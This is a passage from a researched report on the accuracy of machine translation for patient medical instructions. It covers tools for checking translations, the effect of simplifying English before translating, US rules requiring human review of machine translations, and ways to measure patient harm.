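| | Good translations accepted | Bad translations caught |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (all groups) | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Without help, participants caught about half the bad translations, as they would have by guessing. Every aid raised that figure, but even with the table they approved almost a third of the bad ones. Every group except the one given explanations was significantly better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones. The explanation group caught nearly as many bad translations as the table group, but was less accurate overall because it rejected more good ones.

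Backtranslation had a different effect here than it did on the physicians, who seem to have withheld more than half of the good Chinese translations. Human translators wrote the good Spanish translations in this study. Five were left untouched, and five had a trivial change, such as a synonym or a misspelling. Their backtranslations were probably in cleaner English than those of Google's Chinese translations.

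### How far the results apply to medical instructions

Nine of the ten bad translations contained an error the researchers classed as critical. Six reversed the meaning, by adding or removing a "not" or by swapping a word for its opposite. Two left something out and one added something. The tenth only strengthened a word, but the bilingual judges still wanted it reviewed. Each sentence was otherwise a sound human translation. This design makes the results easier to interpret, but it favours aids that expose contradictions. A real page of machine translation can contain several faults at once, some of which are matters of opinion.

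Half of the translations were also bad, far more than a hospital should expect in Spanish. Suppose instead that 5% of sentences are bad and that a sender does as well as the table group. Out of 1,000 sentences, she would send 34 of the 50 bad ones and 144 of the 950 good ones for review, so only about one in five of the sentences sent for review would be bad.

The text was also easy, because the researchers took it from travel guidance and avoided highly technical sentences, so we can infer little from the results about translations of drug doses. Spanish shares many words with English, and some participants tried to work out the translation. An English speaker would find this much harder with Amharic or Chinese. On the other hand, the participants were laypeople, and a doctor would know better which details matter.

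Oksanen's work on farm machinery manuals shows that a checker can do well on planted errors but poorly on real translations. Besides the model that hid errors during backtranslation, he trained a checker that read the English and the translation together and reported differences. It found most of the planted errors, but on real Finnish translations most of its alerts were false because it flagged ordinary differences in how Finnish phrases things. It was also poor at detecting changed units, which a simple rule for comparing numbers and units caught.

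AskQE has had one test on real errors in medical text. Ki and colleagues used biomedical texts in five languages, including Spanish, Russian and Chinese, in which professional translators had marked the errors. Software sorted the scores into "accept" and "reject" without anyone reading the tables. Its decisions matched the translators' ratings 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best of the other automatic scores.

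Accepting every text would apparently have agreed with the translators about as often as AskQE did. A cruder rule in the same test, which rejected a text only if more than five answers differed, agreed with them 74.2% of the time. The texts had 3.4 questions each on average, so this rule must have accepted nearly all of them.

The paper's error counts suggest the same thing. Translators rated 2,267 errors as major or critical, and 2,240 of them seem to be in texts that AskQE accepted. The texts on which AskQE and the translators disagreed contained 1,073 spelling mistakes, which backtranslation tends to hide and which may not matter much to a patient, but they also contained 641 mistranslations. In this form, the score is no use as an automatic filter for medical text. A person reading the full table might do better, as the blood pressure example suggests, but the test didn't include any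 such readers.

### Related tests in 2026

Work published in 2026 has not filled that gap. The backtranslation test by Anyaegbuna and colleagues involved no human decisions either. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) proposes using language models, under human oversight, to flag critical errors before an institution publishes a translation.

Such a model's accuracy could depend heavily on the language. *Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2026) reports tests in which models scored healthcare translations from English into Indian languages. Among closed models given no examples, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for Marathi and 0.13 for Hindi.

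Another experiment gave highlights to people who could read the translation. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) showed 45 online workers machine translations of French speech into English. A computer then had to answer a question from each translated passage. Participants could leave a sentence as it was or spend points on a professional retranslation.

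With highlights, the computer answered 70.0% of questions correctly, compared with 64.6% when participants had no aid. But the highlight group finished with the fewest points, 38.5 on average against 46.9, because its members often spent points to replace any sentence that contained a highlight. The highlights were also better than a hospital could obtain, since the software that made them had a correct English version to work from. Each group had only 15 people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

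Showing people the original next to the translation may not be enough either, even if they can understand the original. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, had 306 people rate AI translations shown beside the source. Some saw a version written to be easy to read, and others saw a revision that kept more of the original. People rated the revision higher for simple stories, but the ratings did not reliably differ for complex literary and philosophical prose. This is a reason to break the comparison into small questions, as AskQE does, although Mao and colleagues did not test that.

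### What a patient would need

All four aids in the Spanish experiment were for the sender. A backtranslation into English would be useless to a patient who reads only Spanish. *Should I Share this Translation?* describes how the other aids would have to change for her. Highlights could stay on the Spanish text and would be more useful because she could read the marked words. The explanation would have to be in Spanish.

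The table needs the most changes. Software would first make another Spanish translation of the English instructions, then write questions from it and answer them from both Spanish versions. If the same system produced both translations, they might share a mistake, such as telling the patient to keep taking a medicine that the doctor wanted her to "hold". Using two different systems would be more likely to expose the mistake. But if it did, the patient would see "stop taking it" beside "keep taking it", with no way to tell which was right.

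These changes would be hardest to make in the languages where patients most need them. Ki and colleagues had the software answer in English because answering directly from the translation worked much less well in their tests. A Somali table would need a model that can produce reliable questions and answers in Somali, and a Somali explanation would need one that writes Somali well. If the model has the same gaps as the translation system, its explanation may be wrong too.

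Length is another obstacle for doctors as well as patients. AskQE generated about 3.4 questions per 25 words in its first tests. At that rate, it would generate about 33 questions for the median set of discharge instructions in the Seattle study, which had 243 words. Ki and colleagues suggest building tables only for translations with a poor quality score, but that would miss dangerous errors in translations that score well.

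## Writing simpler English before translating

Doctors who can't read a translation can still control the English that goes into it. In 2019 Khoong and colleagues advised clinicians to watch their spelling and to avoid complicated grammar, medical jargon and colloquial phrases. The American Medical Association recommends that patient materials be no harder than a US sixth-grader can read. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often miss this target. Plain English is worthwhile for patients and relatives who read the English text, but the evidence that it makes machine translation safer is weaker than the advice suggests. Most of that evidence compares texts that differed in subject as well as style, and few studies have translated both an original text and a rewritten version of it.

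### Which sentences went wrong in San Francisco

Khoong and colleagues tested 647 sentences, and 50 had potentially harmful errors when translated into Chinese. Three features of the English predicted these errors. The odds ratios below compare the odds of such an error with and without each feature, after adjusting for the others. For example, if 6.5% of correctly spelled sentences have such errors, an odds ratio of 3.1 means that about 18% of misspelled ones do.

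| Feature of the English | Harmful with it | Harmful without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Harmful sentences it might explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 29 of 251 | 21 of 396 | 2.4 (1.2–4.9) | 16 |
| Spelling or grammar slips | 11 of 44 | 39 of 603 | 3.1 (1.4–7.2) | 8 |
| Colloquial English | 4 of 10 | 46 of 637 | 5.9 (1.4–24.7) | 3 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how many of the 50 harmful sentences would be avoided if sentences with the feature were harmful only as often as those without it. Colloquial English has the highest odds ratio but accounts for the fewest of them, because only ten sentences contained it.

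Even the 16 for medical terms is probably too high. Once the researchers allowed for other features, medical terms predicted whether a translation was harmful but not whether it was wrong. A mistake about an aneurysm is likely to do more harm than a mistake in a greeting, however simply the doctor writes. One doctor explained "abdominal aortic aneurysm" as "an outpouching of the major blood vessel in your body". Google translated "aortic aneurysm" correctly but got the explanation wrong, turning the outpouching into an "evacuation" in Spanish and an "exudation" in Chinese.

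The predictors were different in Spanish, although the English source text was the same. Harmful errors were more common in instructions above an eighth-grade reading level (odds ratio 4.0) and in sentences about follow-up (3.5). Only 15 Spanish sentences were harmful, so both figures are imprecise.

Averages like these can also miss the worst error. The team classed 31 sentences as using ordinary words in an unusual way. Only one of them, the instruction to "hold" the kidney medicine, was harmful in either language, so the category did not predict harm.

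Another sentence gave a long list of symptoms for which the patient should return, including "if you pass out", which became "If you pass" in Chinese. In an article by Kurtzman for the University of California, San Francisco, Khoong blamed the complicated sentence structure. The idiom seems at least as likely a cause, since the Spanish translation was "if it happens outside". Splitting up the sentence might not have helped if "pass out" had stayed in.

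### Two studies of Google's older software

Google began moving to neural translation in late 2016. Two studies often used to support plain English tested the statistical system that came before.

The first is the diabetes leaflet study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, which concluded that Google Translate was accurate on simple sentences and less accurate on harder ones. The strongest correlation between reading level and translation quality was −0.66, for meaning in Chinese. But the study tested only six sentences, and with so few, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

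One of the easier sentences, "Take medicines the way your doctor tells you", has a grade level of 3.7. All three evaluators found Google's Chinese version impossible to understand. It scored 2.33 out of 5 for severity, the same as the hardest sentence, in which Google changed "medicine" to "Chinese medicine". The professional Spanish translator also mistranslated the easier sentence, telling patients to take the medicine their doctor had prescribed and leaving out the instruction about how to take it. "Eat more fruits, vegetables, beans, and whole grains" has the same grade level, but Google translated it with almost no trouble.

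In a second, larger study at the University of Arizona, 88 clinicians contributed 100 typical instructions of up to three sentences, which researchers ran through Google Translate into Spanish in January 2016. The instructions ranged from a first-grade to a graduate reading level. Nine translations were rated unsafe by at least one of four bilingual raters. Each extra grade of reading difficulty raised the odds of an unsafe translation by about 12%, and mentioning a medicine multiplied them by 4.9 (95% interval 1.07 to 22.7). Both estimates are uncertain because only nine translations were rated unsafe. The medicine result is also hard to act on, because a doctor can't leave the drug out of a prescription. The researchers suggested keeping doses in a structured part of the visit summary instead of repeating them in free text.

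They also tested backtranslation, and the bilingual raters judged the resulting English safe for six of the nine unsafe translations. In one, the Spanish made it unclear which dose was for ibuprofen and which was for acetaminophen, but the backtranslation put each dose beside the right drug. Readers who knew only English were more suspicious of the backtranslations overall, so a doctor might have caught some of the six.

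### Four emergency instructions in 2026

Wu and colleagues tested whether newer systems cope with more complex instructions. An emergency physician wrote four sets, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy, and colleagues revised them. Each was 65 to 109 words long, with a reading level between sixth and ninth grade. The team translated them with the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate available in September 2024. One hospital translator per language, who did not know which system had produced each text, scored the translations from 1 to 5 on fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity.

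| Average of the four scores | ChatGPT-4 | Copilot | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 3.75 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 3.94 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Vietnamese | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.69 |

Scores did not differ significantly by reading level, and the paper gives no separate averages for the easier and harder texts. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter, because the range of reading levels was narrow and each level had its own medical topic. A harder topic could have hidden the benefit of an easier text. Each average in the table also comes from only 16 scores, given by one person to four texts on four criteria.

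The harmful errors by Copilot and Google are more useful. The paper reports five, although its breakdown gives six, with two Albanian texts and one Portuguese text for each system. All of them involved abbreviations or the explanation of a diagnosis or test result.

Some of the errors came from wording that a doctor could have changed. Google left "PCP" (primary care physician) untranslated in both Albanian and Portuguese, so the patient might not know whom to call. In the pregnancy instructions, it translated "dates" into Albanian as "appointments". Other errors had no obvious cause in the English. ChatGPT-4 dropped "fetal" from "fetal heart rate" in Albanian, and all three systems mistranslated the common word "reassuring".

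### A complex letter that scored higher in Arabic

*Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small Australian pilot, seems to contradict the usual advice. It used two fictional palliative care documents, a short summary for a patient with dementia and a jargon- and abbreviation-filled letter between doctors about a patient with leukaemia. Six systems translated both documents into Arabic and Chinese, and five translated them into Vietnamese. Software then scored how closely each translation matched a professional one, from 0 to 1, using BLEU, which counts matching words, and METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms.

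| Average across systems | BLEU, simple | BLEU, complex | METEOR, simple | METEOR, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Vietnamese | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The Chinese results fit the advice to write simpler English, but in Arabic all six systems scored higher on METEOR with the complex letter. Li and colleagues suggest that longer sentences give a system more clues to the correct Arabic word forms. But the average Arabic score on BLEU did not change, with three systems improving and three getting worse.

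The professional Arabic translation had also started as an AI draft, which a translator corrected. If the translator changed less of the draft for the technical letter, the systems' output would match the professional version more closely without being more accurate. Nobody read the translations for errors, and the two documents differ in far more than complexity. The result gives reason to doubt that one rule suits every language, but it doesn't justify writing complicated English for Arabic speakers.

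Plain language doesn't guarantee a good translation either. In *Evaluating the feasibility and utility of machine translation for patient education materials*, Ugas, Calamia and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate five plain-language pamphlets from a Canadian cancer centre into five languages. Professional translations were significantly better in every language, and reading level was unrelated to the scores. But all the pamphlets were fairly easy to read, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

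### Rewriting the text and translating it again

Changing a text and translating both versions is a much better test, because the subject stays the same. *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (Ki and Carpuat, 2025) is the largest such study of simplification, though it used general text, not medical text. It compared 21 ways of having AI models rewrite English before a small language model translated it into German, Russian or Chinese. Asking for simpler text worked best, even compared with asking for text that would be easy to translate.

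The gains were small. On a quality score from 0 to 1, simplification raised the Chinese translations from 0.794 to 0.802 and the Russian ones from 0.868 to 0.891. Keeping a rewrite only when quality estimation software scored its translation higher than the original's raised the Chinese score further, to 0.819. Bilingual readers then compared 20 pairs of translations per language. In German and Chinese they favoured the translations of the simplified English, but in Russian they found the translations of the original English more fluent and closer in meaning.

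Rewrites that were easier to translate tended to keep less of the original meaning. When people compared simplified sentences with the originals, they judged in 8 of 90 ratings that the rewrite had kept the meaning only partly or not at all. Such changes may be tolerable in a news story, but in a discharge sheet they could give a patient the wrong dose, even if the simplified sentence is translated perfectly.

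AI rewriting causes similar trouble in medicine. The review *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* found that about 2% to 7% of simplified reports contained invented content or distorted qualifiers that mattered clinically. A doctor can at least read and correct the simplified English, which she can't do with the Chinese translation. But the primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area who edited English AI drafts missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones.

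Making sentences explicit may help machine translation more than making them shorter. Miyata and Fujita (2021), in *Understanding Pre-Editing for Black-Box Neural Machine Translation*, had professional translators make small changes to 100 Japanese sentences, checking the machine's English, Chinese or Korean output after each change. A quarter of the sentences came from hospital conversations. Of the 150 translations of those sentences, 14 were satisfactory before editing and 149 were after. The edited sentences were on average slightly longer than the originals and grammatically more complex. Stating the meaning and sentence structure explicitly helped, as did replacing rare words.

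These editors could read the output and try again, often several times per sentence, and they graded their own results. A doctor who knows no Chinese would be guessing which edits had worked, so she shouldn't expect nearly as much improvement. Japanese also leaves out subjects and objects more freely than English, although hurried clinical notes often leave them out too. Miyata and Fujita cite a German–English test of nine common rules for clear technical writing, such as avoiding the passive. The rules improved the output of older translation systems but not of a neural one.

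### One instruction before and after

The instruction below is invented, except for the kidney sentence, which is a shortened version of the one from San Francisco. Each problem in the last column comes from a real translation.

| Before | After | What the old wording led to |
|---|---|---|
| You were seen in the ED today. | You came to the emergency department today. | "Education department" in Chinese |
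| Hold the kidney medicine until you can speak with your kidney doctor. | Stop taking the kidney medicine. Do not take it again until your kidney doctor tells you to. | "Keep taking" in Chinese |
| F/u with PCP in 2 wks. | See your primary care doctor in two weeks. | "PCP" left in English in Albanian |
| Return if you pass out or skip meals. | Come back to the emergency department if you faint or stop eating. | "Happens outside" in Spanish, "jump over" a meal in Chinese |

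Rewriting the second row required a medical decision. Under the original wording, the patient can restart the medicine after speaking to the kidney doctor, but under the new wording she has to wait for permission. The doctor probably meant that she should wait, but an AI or a clerk rewriting it would have to guess.

A reading-level score would not have prompted this change. The usual formula is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. It puts the original kidney sentence at grade 6.8, but rates the safer version, which only replaces "Hold" with "Stop taking", as harder, at grade 7.6. The Arizona researchers proposed showing doctors the reading level as they type, which would help with rattlesnake sentences but not with this one.

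Rewriting can remove abbreviations, typos, idioms and words with a second meaning. Newer systems may need less rewriting, since GPT-4 translated "hold" correctly into Russian in 2025. Rewriting doesn't help when the software lacks a word, as when Google translated "antibiotics" into Tigrinya as "insecticide". It also doesn't stop a system from dropping a "not" or adding a plausible detail. The German and Chinese translations of simplified text also read more fluently, so any remaining errors could be harder for the patient to notice.

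Drug names should be left as they are rather than simplified. The Albanian and Portuguese translators in the 2026 emergency study wanted them kept in English so that patients could recognise them at the pharmacy. A doctor could give a language model that instruction, which would have prevented "Coumadin" from being translated as "soybean".

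## Human review before the patient sees the text

A translation system can drop a "not" even when the English is clear, and a doctor who reads only English won't notice the error. US regulations require a qualified translator to review machine translations of important medical text. These regulations implement Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care on grounds that include national origin. They treat help for people with limited English as part of that protection.

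### What the rule requires

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the current regulations in May 2024. They cover any health programme that receives money from HHS, even indirectly. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) say in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that the regulations cover virtually every US health care organisation.

According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online copy of the regulations, a machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" in any of three cases:

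- The text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is "essential".
- The original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

An instruction about the dose of a blood thinner meets the second condition, and most discharge sheets contain enough technical language to meet the third. Even a plain appointment reminder is useless if the date is wrong. In *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, an article from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, Nguyen (2026) notes that HHS considered requiring review of every machine translation and chose not to. That decision makes little difference for discharge instructions, since most of them need review anyway.

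The rule doesn't define a review. Under an earlier HHS position, quoted by the translation industry news site Slator, the translator had to have checked the text for accuracy "and edited it as needed". The current wording doesn't mention editing or a deadline. However, hospitals must make their language help "accurate and timely", so a reviewer who spots a wrong dose can't leave it uncorrected.

*Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines a qualified translator as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, can translate accurately and impartially without omissions or additions, and follows professional ethics, including confidentiality. The definition doesn't require a particular certificate or degree, but HHS does not accept employees' own word for their proficiency.

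Hospitals can have "qualified bilingual staff", but that category covers only spoken language. A nurse qualified to talk to patients in Spanish isn't automatically qualified to review a Spanish discharge sheet. Neither is an interpreter, whose qualification is also for spoken language.

In a 2024 letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, HHS explained how it reads the rule. It accepted that in an emergency, such as when an ambulance worker has no other way to talk to a patient, the review may have to happen after the patient sees the text. A translator must then check the text as soon as practicable. Outside an emergency, the letter doesn't clearly allow a late review just because there is a long queue for translators. The letter is not itself binding, although Nguyen still treated it as part of the federal framework in May 2026.

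### Status and enforcement in 2026

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions on gender identity in the 2024 regulations, but the ruling did not affect the review requirement. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirmed in June that the rest of the regulations remained in force, and the review requirement was still in the online version on July 20, 2026.

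Three days later, HHS changed how it enforces an older law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which also prohibits national-origin discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS used to treat some policies as discriminatory because of their effects, even unintended ones. It now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination. The announcement doesn't mention Section 1557 or translation.

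Enforcement of the review rule could still weaken if HHS came to read Section 1557 in the same way, because intent would be hard to prove. A hospital that skips review probably wants to save time, not to disadvantage Somali speakers. But the review rule sets a specific duty, and an investigator can find out whether a translator reviewed a document without asking about anyone's motives.

HHS also plans to propose new Section 1557 regulations. The Center for Reproductive Rights, a legal advocacy group, expects them to concern sex discrimination, but HHS had not published the text when the group wrote about the plan.

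HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints case by case, giving particular weight to the importance of the communication. It can order a hospital to correct the problem. Patients can also sue in some circumstances.

Enforcement that starts with a complaint works badly against fluent errors, because a patient who doesn't know her instructions are wrong has no reason to complain. The office's recent cases on communication involved failures that the patient could notice, as a deaf patient notices when no sign language interpreter has come. In April 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it had resolved two complaints that health providers had denied deaf patients effective communication. In September, HHS (2026) reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf emergency patient.

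Nguyen reports that Texas requires health providers to disclose their use of AI in care and California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A California bill, AB 1242, would go further by stating that unreviewed AI output does not count as translation by a qualified translator. A committee held the bill in August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025).

### From draft to release

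The rule leaves the procedure to each hospital. The sequence below would satisfy the rule and address errors that the San Francisco and Seattle teams found.

1. The doctor writes the instructions and removes typos, abbreviations and idioms.
2. Software translates them and sets each English sentence beside its translation.
3. A qualified translator reads the English sentence first and then the translation. She checks drug names, doses, units, negatives and the urgency of warnings, and corrects what is wrong.
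4. If the English is unclear, she asks the doctor. A translator who meets "hold the kidney medicine" shouldn't have to guess.
5. The hospital gives the patient the corrected translation and the English copy. US rules also require discharge papers to come with a notice that free language help is available. Hospitals must provide this notice in English and at least 15 other languages common in the state.
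6. If the patient has already left with an uncorrected version, someone calls with an interpreter to explain any change that matters.

The last step, getting the correction to patients who already have the old version, is easy to neglect. Correcting a page on a hospital website doesn't help a patient who is still following a printed copy of the old one.

At the pace of the Boston linguists, the median Seattle document takes about 55 minutes to translate, and Martos and colleagues put the full turnaround at 90 to 120 minutes at best. If a machine draft halved the translator's time, the total would fall to roughly 63 to 93 minutes. That would help, but many patients would still have gone home before the translation was ready.

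Translators who spend half as long on each document can handle twice as many, which shortens the queue. When the wait is several days, the half hour saved on any one document barely changes how soon that document is ready. A hospital with no Somali translator gains nothing for Somali documents, because it has nobody to review the drafts.

Martos and colleagues expect review to need less time and effort as the software improves, but they did not measure either. They also name cost as a barrier to professional translation but give no price. To work out its own costs, a hospital would need to count the translator's minutes per document, including time spent on drafts that turn out to be unusable.

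### How many errors a reviewer would have to catch

The Seattle translators scored machine translations but did not correct them, so their results can't show how well review works. The table uses those results to show what share of the faulty machine-translated sections a reviewer would have to repair to match the professionals' error rate, assuming she adds no new errors.

| 148 sections per language | Clinically impactful errors, machine | Same, professional | Share to repair |
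|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 | 10 | None |
| Chinese | 77 | 29 | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 60 | 20 | 67% |
| Somali | 136 | 19 | 86% |

The reviewer would find a serious fault in nearly every section of the Somali translation. Correcting it could take as long as translating from scratch, and the draft might also lead her to use wording she would not have chosen herself.

The machine's Spanish text, by contrast, already had as few bad sections as the professionals', so a reviewer who caught only half of them would leave half as many as the professionals did. But the reviewer would read about 14 acceptable sections for every bad one, and it is hard to stay alert when a draft is nearly always right. The paper on the Baltimore–Washington simulation suggests this as one possible reason why doctors missed errors in English drafts.

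The rule also treats human and machine translations differently. It requires a person to review a machine translation but lets a qualified translator's work go straight to the patient. This difference is easy to justify for Somali. In Spanish, however, human and machine translations had the same number of bad sections, so on that evidence unreviewed human work is no safer per section than unreviewed machine output. A rule based on measured error rates would have to treat the two alike in Spanish, but it would also require every hospital to keep testing its software and its translators.

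### Whether fluent drafts mislead reviewers

A reviewer can see the English original, so fluency can mislead her only if she relies on the translation instead of comparing the two. An experiment by Martindale, Duh and Carpuat provides some evidence of how tempting that is. Professional translators who saw only a translation judged its accuracy largely by its fluency, and they found some inadequate translations believable.

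If reviewers read the translation first and check the English only when something seems odd, those believable errors are the most likely to get past them. Reading the English first should help, because the reviewer then knows what each translated sentence has to contain before she sees how well it reads. The experiment did not test this, but it did show that the same translators could score accuracy separately once they had the source.

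With the English beside each section, the Seattle scorers also found clinically impactful errors in a fifth of the sections that professionals had translated into Chinese, even though professional text presumably reads well. But they only had to look for errors. A hospital reviewer also has to fix them and get the page out while a family waits, and she may be under pressure to approve what looks fine.

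A hospital could measure how many errors its reviewers miss by adding test documents with known errors to their usual work. Half the errors should be in fluent sentences and half in clumsy ones. If reviewers catch a changed dose less often when the sentence reads well, fluency is misleading them. If they miss both kinds equally often, haste or fatigue is the more likely cause, and hiring more reviewers would help more than training them to distrust good prose.

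Few corrections could mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are not looking closely, so counting corrections can't establish either. The Boston pilot of Claude's Spanish translations has this limitation because its count of one clinically significant error includes only what a single doctor noticed.

### Warnings, English copies and interpreters

When no translator is available in time, a hospital can still give the patient some protection. In 2019, Khoong and colleagues recommended that clinicians warn the patient that a machine translated the text, provide the English as well, and have an interpreter go through the instructions while the patient reads along. They based this advice on the errors they had found and did not test any of the measures on patients.

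**Warnings** are the cheapest safeguard. HHS's 2024 letter recommends telling patients that a machine-translated document may contain errors if the law doesn't require a translator to review it. A warning discloses where the text came from and gives people a reason to ask questions, but the same warning on every page doesn't show which lines are wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, randomly placed hedges made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also somewhat less likely to accept right ones. A warning on a discharge sheet could have both effects.

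If patients also receive the English text, someone else can check the translation. Kurtzman reports that the San Francisco team wanted English-speaking relatives or friends to be able to compare the two versions. A pharmacist or the patient's next doctor can also read the English, even if nobody at home can.

The English copy's usefulness depends on who reads it. In the museum study of translated messages, visitors could see the original Spanish, and those who knew little of it still followed the misleading translations. A teenage son who speaks good English may not know that "hold" means "stop taking". US rules forbid hospitals to rely on untrained relatives as interpreters except in narrow circumstances, so an English copy can only supplement the hospital's own help.

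**An interpreter's read-through** is the most promising of the three because it gives the patient something to compare the translation with. The doctor reads each instruction aloud in English, and an interpreter, by phone or video if necessary, repeats it in Chinese while the patient follows the machine's written translation. If she hears "stop taking the kidney medicine" but reads that she should keep taking it, she can point out the conflict, even though neither she nor the doctor can read both texts.

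This works only if the interpreter translates from the doctor's English. If he reads the machine's Chinese aloud instead, the patient hears the same mistake she is reading, from a person she trusts. She also has to be able to read, follow the page at the speed of the conversation, and be willing to interrupt. Omissions are probably harder to catch than contradictions, since she has to notice that a sentence she has just heard is missing from the page. Speaking and interpreting a 243-word document might take four or five minutes, plus questions, which is a small fraction of the time needed for a written translation.

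The closest test is the London myeloma study, in which volunteers understood more after an interpreted consultation if their consent form was bilingual rather than only in English. But a professional translated the bilingual form, so the result doesn't show whether patients would have caught a machine's errors.

A read-through also doesn't replace the legally required review, unless the interpreter is a qualified translator and has the written translation in front of them. A hospital could do the read-through at the bedside and have a translator check the text afterwards, which would give the patient some protection in the hours before that check.

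### Hospitals trying AI translation in 2026

*Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Monash Health, one of Australia's largest health services, is developing and evaluating an AI tool with its maker, Heidi, to translate spoken conversations in real time. The tool will at first cover ten languages. About 45% of Monash's patients speak a language other than English at home. Monash will keep using professional interpreters, especially for complex care and sensitive conversations.

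The tool's stated aims are to improve safety, reduce misunderstandings and help patients share in decisions, but the announcement doesn't name any outcome that would show whether it achieves them. The company that sells the tool is also helping to evaluate it, so it would be better for an independent group to choose the measures and publish the results, whatever they are.

Live speech is also harder to check than a written page. A translator can't review a sentence before the patient hears it, and nobody can correct it afterwards unless the system keeps a record. Reserving interpreters for complex care reduces the risk, but a simple conversation can become complex without warning. A patient might mention a drug allergy when staff ask what she wants for lunch.

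Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a stricter way to judge voice systems. Clinicians would decide in advance which failures are unacceptable, and any one of them could block a system's release, however good its average performance, because average scores can hide a few dangerous translations among many good ones. In a hypothetical example, a system misses a warning sign that a Somali speaker reports after an operation. Nobody has tested the framework.

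St James's Hospital in Dublin is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 it was asking technology companies for quotations and had no trial under way. It hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, or about 26 times a day, according to the Carlow Nationalist's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026). If the hospital later buys a system, interpreter bookings will be the easiest figure to track. A fall would show that it had spent less on interpreters, but not whether patients understood what staff told them.

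### What would show that a safeguard prevents harm

The main studies measured experts' or volunteers' opinions of translations, or how they used them in an experiment. In San Francisco and Seattle, clinicians and translators rated the harm an error could cause. The 65 physicians who judged Chinese translations made hypothetical decisions. The London study tested understanding, but its readers were volunteers without myeloma. None of these studies counted medication mistakes or return visits, so none can show that a safeguard prevented one.

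Expert ratings are still useful. A translation that reverses a drug instruction is dangerous even if a particular patient doesn't follow it, and it is better to catch it before release. But ratings don't measure how often patients would have noticed the error themselves, from the pharmacy label or from what the interpreter told them. If a safeguard removes half the dangerous errors, but mainly ones that patients would have noticed anyway, it might prevent much less than half the harm.

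Trials that count harm have to be large. Suppose that 5% of patients return to the emergency department within a few days, and that reviewed translations would cut this to 4%. A trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Medication mistakes are a more practical measure if they are more common. To detect a fall from 20% to 15%, about 900 patients per group would be enough. Staff could phone each patient with an interpreter after two days and ask which medicines they were taking, how much and how often. (All four rates are invented.)

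Monash provides 4.5 million episodes of care a year, so it could reach either number. It could introduce a safeguard in randomly chosen clinics first and compare them with the others. It would be ethical to compare two forms of language help that are both in use, but not to refuse help to one group.

### The cost of waiting or giving nothing

Review protects patients only if they get the reviewed text in time to use it. Khoong told Kurtzman about an emergency patient who spoke no English and went home with a collar for an injured neck and accurate instructions in English, not knowing that the collar had to be worn. The patient found out only after coming back with both and asking what the instructions said.

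Martos and colleagues cite research linking limited English to poorer understanding of care, worse adherence to treatment, worse outcomes and more frequent serious safety events. These are associations, and people with limited English may also have less money or worse insurance, so missing translations may not explain all of the difference. Youdelman and de Kervor mention a study that identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases connected with missing language services. These cases are evidence that such failures can cause serious harm, but they don't show how often that happens.

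The table compares five policies using invented figures for 1,000 patients. In this example, 60 patients are harmed if none get a written translation, and 20 if all get a perfect one. Errors in unreviewed translations harm another 16 if the software handles the language well and another 60 if it handles the language badly. Review reduces the number harmed by errors to 4 in either case. Half of any harm happens in the first three days.

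| Patients harmed per 1,000 (invented) | Software good in the language | Software bad in the language |
|---|---|---|
| No written translation | 60 | 60 |
| Unreviewed translation at discharge | 36 | 80 |
| Reviewed translation at discharge | 24 | 24 |
| Reviewed translation three days later | 42 | 42 |
| Unreviewed at discharge, corrected after three days | 30 | 52 |

Prompt review is best in both columns. When it isn't possible, the better choice depends on how well the software translates the language. If it translates well, handing over the unreviewed text and correcting it later is safer than waiting (30 against 42). If it translates badly, waiting is safer (42 against 52), and an unreviewed translation that nobody corrects is worse than no translation.

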